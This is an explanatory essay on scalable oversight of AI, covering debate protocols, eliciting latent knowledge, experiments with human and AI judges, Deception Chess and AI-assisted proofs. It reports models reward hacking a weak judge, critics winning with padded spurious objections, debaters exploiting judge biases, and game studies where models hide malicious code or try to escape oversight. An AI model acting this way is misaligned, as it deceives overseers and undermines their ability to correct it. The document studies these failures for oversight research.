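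Suppose two thirds of published studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to bring their share down to half, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a proof, a single wrong step invalidates the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of steps. If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

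An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, which is demanding when her knowledge is intuitive. A network might correctly predict that a drug works, from patterns in millions of records, without being able to assess the individual studies that a person would cite. The protocol would protect against false answers from that network, but it would also reject this correct one.

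The proof shows that Bob can produce suitable probabilities with a moderate multiple of Alice's computing power, but this multiple grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Nobody could run the procedure that the proof uses to construct Bob, because it requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

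### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. He uses the structure of the argument to work out the probability of picking each subclaim.

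In the drug example, Bob picks a study at random from those that Alice counts as supporting the drug. If she is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of these studies, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one she got wrong. But if Alice claims that only 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can instead object that the claim is too sensitive.

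Over *h* rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*h*. Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and ρ is 4 throughout. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. One debate, which needs one human judgement, has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. About 290 debates would therefore catch it at least 99 per cent of the time.

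This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and because each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Bob also needs to understand only how the subclaims support the conclusion, not which of them are true, so he could challenge a system whose strategy is quite unlike his own. Alice still has to know which of her subclaims are true.

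Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can learn what a person would decide only by asking. In the 1,000-step proof, a checker who wants to be right at least 90 per cent of the time needs at least 800 judgements. Obfuscation therefore limits arguments of this kind, and to overcome that limit a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this the way the strongest known protocols for computer programs do, because it would be like reading the code of a human mind.

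### What debaters have to learn

The theory so far assumes that AI systems have an advantage over humans because they can compute more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the advantage probably lies more in what the systems have learned. Computer scientists generally doubt that any machine, however intelligent, can efficiently solve the hardest cases of problems in NP. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, but Lechner and colleagues think it probably succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature. They also object that earlier proofs assume the debaters already know what the judge will accept, whereas in training they have to learn this from her verdicts.

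In their model, training consists of a series of rounds. A question arrives, a Proposer answers yes or no, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which of them is the real one. They never see the true answer, and each wrong answer by the Proposer counts as a mistake. The difficulty of learning depends on two numbers:

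- *d* is the smallest number of mistakes to which the best cooperating debaters can be sure of limiting themselves if the judge is always reliable.
- *k* is the number of rounds in which the judge gives the wrong verdict.

Lechner and colleagues found a case where cooperating debaters learn almost at once but adversarial ones may never learn. The judge always gives the true answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is "no", but the Proposer can reliably defend that answer only by guessing a secret argument, different for each question. Cooperating debaters answer "no" to all the ordinary questions and learn the answer to the special one from the judge's first verdict on it, so they make at most one mistake.

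An adversarial Proposer tries to minimize the number of debates it loses in the worst case. In that case, it faces only ordinary questions and loses half of them by guessing badly, so nothing it does about the special question can reduce its worst-case losses. A Proposer that ignores the verdicts and guesses at the special question forever therefore counts as optimal, even though it will be wrong half the time if that question keeps coming up.

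This shows that winning debates and learning the truth are different goals, but it is weak evidence that real adversaries would fail. A Proposer that remembered the special answer would do just as well in the worst case and better otherwise, and ordinary training would probably favour it. Cooperation is also risky. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty because they could agree on a consistent set of lies. The cooperating debaters in the model can't do this because their shared goal is to find the truth, but producing systems with that goal is the purpose of the training.

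The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. Lechner and colleagues proved that in some cases *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes on the order of *d* × *k*. Their example is like finding out whether any of 80 keys fits a lock, when the debaters can try two keys per round. With a reliable judge, they need 40 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make 20 mistakes, so *d* is 20. If the judge may wrongly reject the right key up to 50 times, the debaters have to try every key 51 times before they can rule it out, which takes 2,040 rounds and causes about 1,020 mistakes.

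In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels need not cause many more than 50 extra mistakes. Debate is more fragile because a verdict covers only the arguments the debaters made. This is a worst case, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. Random errors would usually do less damage.

### Knowledge without an argument

If a system knows something only by generalising from data, overseers might try to check how it generalises instead of asking it to argue for each answer. Barnes and Christiano mention one such approach, which Christiano called "learning the prior" and which later became known as "imitative generalisation". It aims to put what a network would learn from data into notes that people can read.

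A program searches for a set of notes *z* that makes this score as high as possible:

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes. The second measures how well people who have read them predict each known result *y*ᵢ from the case *x*ᵢ. For infections in newborns, the notes might list warning signs. They would score well if they were medically plausible and helped readers predict the results of past blood tests. Developers would then train a model to imitate what people with the notes would conclude about new cases, so the model's answers would depend on beliefs that people had examined.

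This would do roughly what researchers did by hand when they interviewed experienced nurses, and it would probably work for a few dozen signs. If the knowledge consists of thousands of faint regularities, the notes might be longer than anyone could read. Reviewers would then need AI help to judge whether the notes were plausible, perhaps through debate, and the problem of hidden flaws would return. Shorter notes would be easier to check but leave out some of what the network has learned.

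*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a more direct approach. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the video believe the diamond is safe, but the system's internal activity may reflect the theft. The developers want to train a "reporter" that reads this activity and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

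People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. One translates what the system has represented. The other works out what a person who saw the video would believe. The two agree in every case that people judge correctly but disagree when the thief fools the camera, which is when an overseer most needs the truth.

A translation may also be hard to define. The system might predict the video accurately without representing anything that closely matches a diamond, perhaps because it divides the world into different things. Someone would then have to decide which of its internal states count as the diamond being in the vault. The further its concepts are from human ones, the more complicated a correct translation becomes, and the more likely training is to produce the reporter that predicts what people think. Christiano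 and his co-authors considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalties for complexity, but for each one they could describe a system on which it would fail.

### True evidence and biased judges

Even if the truthful side always wins, the judge can form a distorted view of the facts. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate in which the judge correctly concludes that a bridge is unsafe and nobody makes a false statement. The winning debater can still choose evidence that also suggests the bridge's maintenance was neglected, a question the judge was never asked to consider.

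This problem has been analysed in doubly-efficient debate. A debater shifts each probability slightly up or down according to a second claim unrelated to the verdict. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. But the transcript reveals more about the second claim as the number of rounds grows, until there is nothing left to reveal.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to the average shift over recent rounds as well as to single statements. The smallest detectable shift falls with the square root of the number of rounds checked, so a check over 100 rounds can detect shifts a tenth as large as a check on one, but the judge has to do more work. The check is designed for a steady bias in stated probabilities and may not help against a debater who presents accurate facts selectively. The analysis also measures what a transcript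 reveals, not what a human reader would believe after reading it.

The judge's mistakes are a more basic problem, because most of these theorems treat human judgement on the smallest questions as the standard of truth. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of step, even a protocol that works perfectly will lead to the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which reduces random errors. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of 25 will be right about 85 per cent of the time. But on a question that only 40 per cent of people judge correctly, the same vote will be right only about 15 per cent of the time.

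Training debaters to win rewards them for steering arguments towards such questions, and they can learn to do this without knowing why it works. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that researchers have widely studied people's biases in other work with computers but rarely in scalable oversight. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

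A lasting bias also means that *k* in the model of Lechner and colleagues keeps growing as long as training continues. If judges get 1 per cent of a million rounds wrong, *k* is 10,000. With *d* at 20, the debaters could make on the order of 200,000 mistakes, or about one in five answers.

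## Experiments in which people judge AI debates and advice

Only experiments can show how often judges of a debate go wrong, but such experiments are hard to design. The judges have to know less than the debaters, since otherwise they would not need a debate, but the researchers need the right answer to check the judges' verdicts. If a system knew more than any person, nobody could check its overseer's verdicts, so every experiment has to use a stand-in for that situation.

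Experiments usually simulate the judge's disadvantage by withholding a text from the judge, using a weak AI model in place of a human judge, or asking people technical questions about a subject they have no training in. Researchers mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right only half the time.

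### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took part as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software, so a round revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story.

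Judges gave a probability for each answer and could stop whenever they liked. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended 90 per cent sure of the right answer would lose 0.25 points. If she ended 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer, she would lose 3.4. The formula therefore rewards honest probabilities, and a judge gains by continuing only if she expects to learn something.

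Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, and the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong. The researchers infer that debate would work better with more skilful debaters, while consultancy would work worse with more skilful consultants. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

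Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024, again using stories that the judges couldn't see. Judges did better when the debaters were stronger models, and better still when the researchers had selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. *Confirmation bias* notes that with consultancy in the same work, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

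These results show that an opponent can help a judge find the relevant passage in a long text. They are weaker evidence on whether a judge can assess an argument she finds hard to follow, because people can usually understand the relevant passage in a short story once they read it.

### Weaker models as judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, make much the same criticism. They expect advanced systems to exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as information, so they wanted to test gaps other than information. To run enough tests, they used weaker language models as judges. The tests covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In some tasks the judge could not see a source text that the debaters could see. In others, such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

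Debate beat consultancy on every task. A harder baseline to beat is the judge answering the question without the debaters. Debate beat this baseline on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, though judges did no better after a debate than when they read the text themselves. On tasks without a hidden text, debate gave the weaker judges a small advantage or none.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. In consultancy, judges found the model equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so a developer who trained it on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. Compared with consultancy, debate made judges slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. An opponent therefore seems most useful when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer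 most needs help.

It is unclear how well this applies to people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their AI judges used debates poorly because developers had mostly trained the judges to answer questions directly.

### New experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent test with people, analysing 507 decisions by participants recruited online. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. No text was hidden from the judges, but they knew little about the ten scientific and technological developments being debated, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes.

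Each judge first said what she believed about the general subject, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. She then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge then chose again.

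| Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). The final accuracy is less impressive, because tossing a coin for all 92 judgments would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy, so some of the improvement might have come from people changing their guesses at random.

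The changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, 35 per cent of the people who had been wrong switched to the right statement, while only 11 per cent of those who had been right switched away from it. Random changes would have produced similar rates in both groups, as happened after consultancy (41 and 44 per cent). Debate therefore seems to have helped people tell the true statement from the false one, while consultancy seems only to have made them change their minds. Average confidence also rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

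A further group of 89 people answered a final question about a different aspect of the same subject, to test whether the lesson carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped most when people began with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, compared with 62 to 70 per cent for people who began with the right one. Rahman (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found the reverse for claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream views gained up to 15 percentage points, and sceptics gained about 5. The choice of subjects may explain the difference, because Carro and colleagues deliberately chose ones that few people feel strongly about, such as whether anyone has photographed a black hole. Overseers of AI systems may have stronger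 expectations, particularly about systems they helped to build.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. They describe the task as structurally simple because its difficulty comes from unfamiliar facts rather than long reasoning. For example, a judge who had heard of Concorde could have settled the supersonic debate without help.

### Votes and discussions

A developer could ask several people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping judgments they had already collected into 72 sets of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, and 65.3 per cent was the highest final accuracy of any protocol they tried with people.

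The advantage of weighting is only two groups out of 72. Voting itself helped about as much as expected, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time will be right 65 per cent of the time. Confidence was still somewhat informative about accuracy. Among judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, 75 per cent were right, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

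In one experiment, judges read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before it and 62.2 per cent after.

Reading debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the facts.

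When AI judges discussed a debate among themselves, they tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8 per cent of the time when they were right, but only 17.7 per cent of the time when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during the discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model became slightly worse. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not be the only reason they improved.

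### What a critic can add

A judge assessing a computer program or an answer to a logic puzzle can see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so a critic can help only by analysing them better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on such tasks. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic and said whether the solution was right, and the weaker model then gave a verdict. The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

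Debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. Gemini 3 Flash was among the judges that gained, even though it could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5 per cent for the debater it was judging.

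Elasky and colleagues think a pair succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just repeating it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

A good critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. The judge can work through that input without knowing how the critic found it, so an overseer could benefit from a critic with a non-human strategy as long as the critic produced this kind of evidence. The overseer would have more difficulty with a critic that could tell a program was wrong but could not point to a case where it failed.

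Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that the number of turns made little difference. In the theory of debate, the judge can settle a huge question because each round narrows the dispute. If one round is enough, the experiment hardly tested this narrowing and gave obfuscated arguments little opportunity to develop.

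### Training models to win debates

In all these experiments the debaters were people or models that had already been trained. Developers would use debate mainly during training, when a model can gradually learn what wins and may discover the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method, using mathematics problems. A model solved the problems, and a weaker model, which was not itself being trained, judged whether the answers were right. In the debate version, the first model also learned to criticise its own solutions and earned a reward whenever its criticism persuaded the judge.

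Without a critic, the model quickly learned to satisfy the judge with wrong answers. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a model trained on the true answers. Debate thus recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 per cent

of what the weak judge had cost. The small gain in peak accuracy probably matters less than its stability. On a task where nobody knows the true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would not know when to stop training.

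The result depended on limiting each criticism to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, including those where the solution was right, evidently because the judge mistook length for strength. In similar work described in the paper on the 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

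The researchers acknowledge that a word limit is a crude fix, because some true objections need more than 150 words. The limit would be especially restrictive when the correct reasons are unfamiliar and the critic has to explain them from the beginning. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the model exploited the judge faster, but letting the model reply to the criticism offset this. So additional rounds may matter in training even if they add little when finished models debate.

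### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People might not need a debate if they could learn enough by questioning a model. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an ordinary language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* re-examined the conversations and proposes the less encouraging explanation that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

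That strategy can produce a good score without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, so she gets 65 per cent alone. The model is right 70 per cent of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she will get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79 per cent. This is higher than either score alone, although she hasn't checked any of the model's answers. Her advantage over the model will disappear once it can correctly answer every question she can.

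In the factual part of Bowman's experiment, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may talk for longer about harder questions. On questions about long stories that nobody had time to read, people were neither more nor less accurate after longer conversations.

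The researchers then chose questions that few people could answer, in contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* reports that 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always. The model had initially got exactly three of each person's four questions right. People scored 55 per cent before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its original answers.

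Participants caught the model's mistakes less often than the overall score suggests. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 12, the person had clicked the wrong button, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. The other 40 people, about one in five of all participants, got the right answer by drawing out contradictions or combining what the model told them.

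Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus did not help either.

The main experiment gave its participants, 106 freelancers, better conditions. They had several weeks to answer 48 questions and could check a GPT-4 answer by searching the internet. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The list did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers stress that the results are limited evidence about stronger methods such as a full debate. But they suggest that more time and more sources can strengthen a false belief if the search starts from the model's answer.

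Broader research on teams of people and AI systems has found similar results. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *Confirmation bias* reports their main finding that, on average, a team did worse than the better of its two members working alone. Teams lost most when making decisions and tended to gain when creating content. They did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better.

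People can therefore recognise when to overrule a system if they know the subject, but they often overrule it at the wrong time if they know less than it does. Scalable oversight is meant for the second, harder case. However, the average effect disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Team accuracy is also an imperfect measure of oversight, because an overseer who occasionally rejects a good answer may still be worth having if she prevents a disaster.

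### Wider gaps and shared mistakes

Oversight that works for a slightly stronger system may fail for a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens by having language models play games against one another. One side, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, a simulated AI system tries to escape from a company. The games also included the party game Mafia and a version of debate in which the Guard is the judge.

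They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its play in each role. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public ranking based on users' votes. The pattern depended on the game. As models became more capable, they got better at judging debates but not at misleading the judge. In the code game, attackers improved faster than inspectors, mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they hid them better.

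A developer might narrow the gap by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. But every step has to succeed, and four steps that each work 85 per cent of the time will all work only 52 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the code game and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. The rates fall for stronger systems.

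These percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier playing simplified games, so they are poor predictions of real failure rates. The method also assumes that one number can describe how good a player is, but the attacks on KataGo showed that this is not true in Go. Ratings can represent a difference in skill, but players with the same rating may play in entirely different ways and have different weaknesses.

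Replacing human judges with AI ones introduces another risk, which is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it oversees. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that researchers should report how similar models are and correct for it when one oversees another. Suppose a model and its AI judge each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will share about 10 of every 100 mistakes the model makes. If half their mistakes are the same, it will share 50, even though it is just as accurate.

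This may be hard to avoid when the model uses a non-human strategy. A judge that reasons the same way has the best chance of following the model's reasoning, but is also likely to share its blind spots. A judge with a different strategy would make different mistakes, but might understand the model's reasons no better than a person would.

### Honest and dishonest chess advisers

Chess players on the forum LessWrong tried a more direct test of whether a weak judge can choose between experts. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player faces an opponent he would normally lose to, with advice from three stronger players. He knows that one adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, but not which is which. All three can recommend moves, explain them and criticise one another.

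In the opening game, the player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers had about 1,500 to 1,600. He could expect to score about 2 per cent against them by the Elo formula. Alex's opponent was a computer program that the organiser estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. The game and discussion took two and a half hours, and Alex won.

But at the end Alex still thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had mostly recommended good moves to gain his trust and was waiting for a chance to betray him, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. The same adviser made up a warning that a queen move might get the queen trapped, which kept Alex from playing it. A chess program later showed that the warning was correct and that the move, which the honest adviser had supported, was bad. Later in the game,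 the honest adviser suggested giving up a positional advantage to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone else found the idea too suspicious.

Alex said he had tried to judge the moves instead of the advisers. He recognised many of their suggestions as good, although he would not have thought of them himself. This is some evidence that checking a move can be easier than finding one, at least for a player who can see the point of a move once somebody shows it to him.

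The gap in skill was larger in the second game, in which the player was new to chess and his advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on a popular website. He lost after a dishonest adviser persuaded him to take a rook, which let his opponent capture his queen, even though the honest adviser insisted that the move was a terrible blunder. The player was short of time and sometimes confused by chess notation. Yet he was sure that the adviser who recommended taking the rook was lying, and when he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other.

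The player who trusted the wrong person won and the one who identified the liars lost, but this may be chance, since the organiser ran only two games. One of the dishonest advisers also thought he had played his part too badly for the first game to be much evidence about a superhuman AI system. More usefully, the organiser reported that the beginner in the second game could follow only a move or two of any variation. The advisers therefore had to argue from general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his moves that way.

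### The missing gap in strategy

The experiments differ a good deal in what the judges lacked, and in what they could still use to check an argument.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The text of a story | Genuine quotations |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about technology | Whether each side's claims were consistent and plausible |
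| *Confirmation bias*, main experiment | Training in law, surgery or Lojban | Sources on the internet |
| Elasky and colleagues | Skill at programming and puzzles | Test inputs and sample grids |
| *Deception Chess* | Several hundred rating points | A few moves ahead |

In each case, a judge could in principle have closed the gap by reading, studying or practising. The correct side also had reasons that somebody could state in words. Even the chess advisers were people who chose moves much as the player did, only better. The experiments therefore mostly test differences in information or general ability, and hardly test whether people can oversee a system whose correct answer depends on thousands of small heuristics.

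The AI debaters may well have used cognitive strategies unlike those of their human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably recognised the true statement about supersonic flight through network activity that no judge could follow. This did not matter in the debate, because the model could also cite Concorde as evidence. It would matter if the model were right about a question but had no such evidence to cite.

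Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that debate has so far worked better with stronger debaters, but warn that this trend may break down on harder problems if debaters rely on heuristics and struggle to explain how they reached their decisions. They also point out that most experiments record only whether the judge's verdict was right, not whether she found the real flaw. A judge could reject a faulty proof because of a step that was sound, and her verdict would count as correct even though her method will fail on other cases.

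To make such failures visible, they collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban in which experts had identified the errors. One subset contains arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about why. An experiment with this material could measure how often debate leads people to the true flaw, but it would not test arguments whose true reasons nobody can state.

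A comment on *Deception Chess* suggests automating the trials with language models that have access to chess programs of various strengths. Researchers could choose some positions where the best move wins a piece within three moves and others where a program merely prefers one quiet move to another. Advisers would argue for different moves, and amateurs would judge. If the amateurs did well only in positions with a short, concrete justification, that would suggest debate depends on having reasons people can follow, even when one debater knows the right answer.

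The original plan for the trials excluded this case by requiring advisers to explain their own reasoning to the player. They could not have done so for a move they had copied from a chess program without understanding it.

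## The record of checking AI results in science and industry

In November 2026 number theorists received a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that an AI system had helped produce. Nobody had read it from beginning to end or could expect to. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe it, much as chess players must decide whether to trust a program's unexplained move. Unlike in the experiments with human judges, no researcher already knew the right answer. Within a day, specialists in computer-checked proof had declared the proof correct.

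### Algorithms that people could simplify

An easier case had come up six weeks earlier. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and after decades of trying to do substantially better, many computer scientists assumed it was impossible. They made a similar assumption about *n*³ steps for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, and they used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard as well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. An internal Anthropic model had discovered the central algorithm. (The interest is theoretical. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1 per cent, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous.)

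Experts could understand the model's idea. The usual fast methods for multiplying two large tables of numbers compute every entry of the result. The new algorithm starts from a method published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and skips every branch that affects only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. They then simplified, strengthened and extended the model's version. With the model's help they also found slightly faster algorithms, but left them out because they were much more complicated. The teachers of the bishop-and-knight checkmate made a similar choice when they accepted a slower win that people could remember.

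Others soon simplified the result further. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, report that two researchers, helped by swarms of AI agents, cut the explanation of the central routine from about 18 pages to 7. Chan and colleagues then solved 3SUM by a different route in about five pages. Their version also settled a related question that the original approach seemed unable to settle. They mention an AI-generated, computer-checked solution online that seemed to use the same main idea but had no written explanation.

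In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar case from later that month. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. The method makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

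AI systems can therefore find things that experts missed for decades, using methods that experts can learn. But people choose which results to rewrite, so these cases are not a random sample. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that in October OpenAI released 722 papers of new results, each of which took its models three hours on average. Later that month, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) singled out one AI proof because human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs.

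### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

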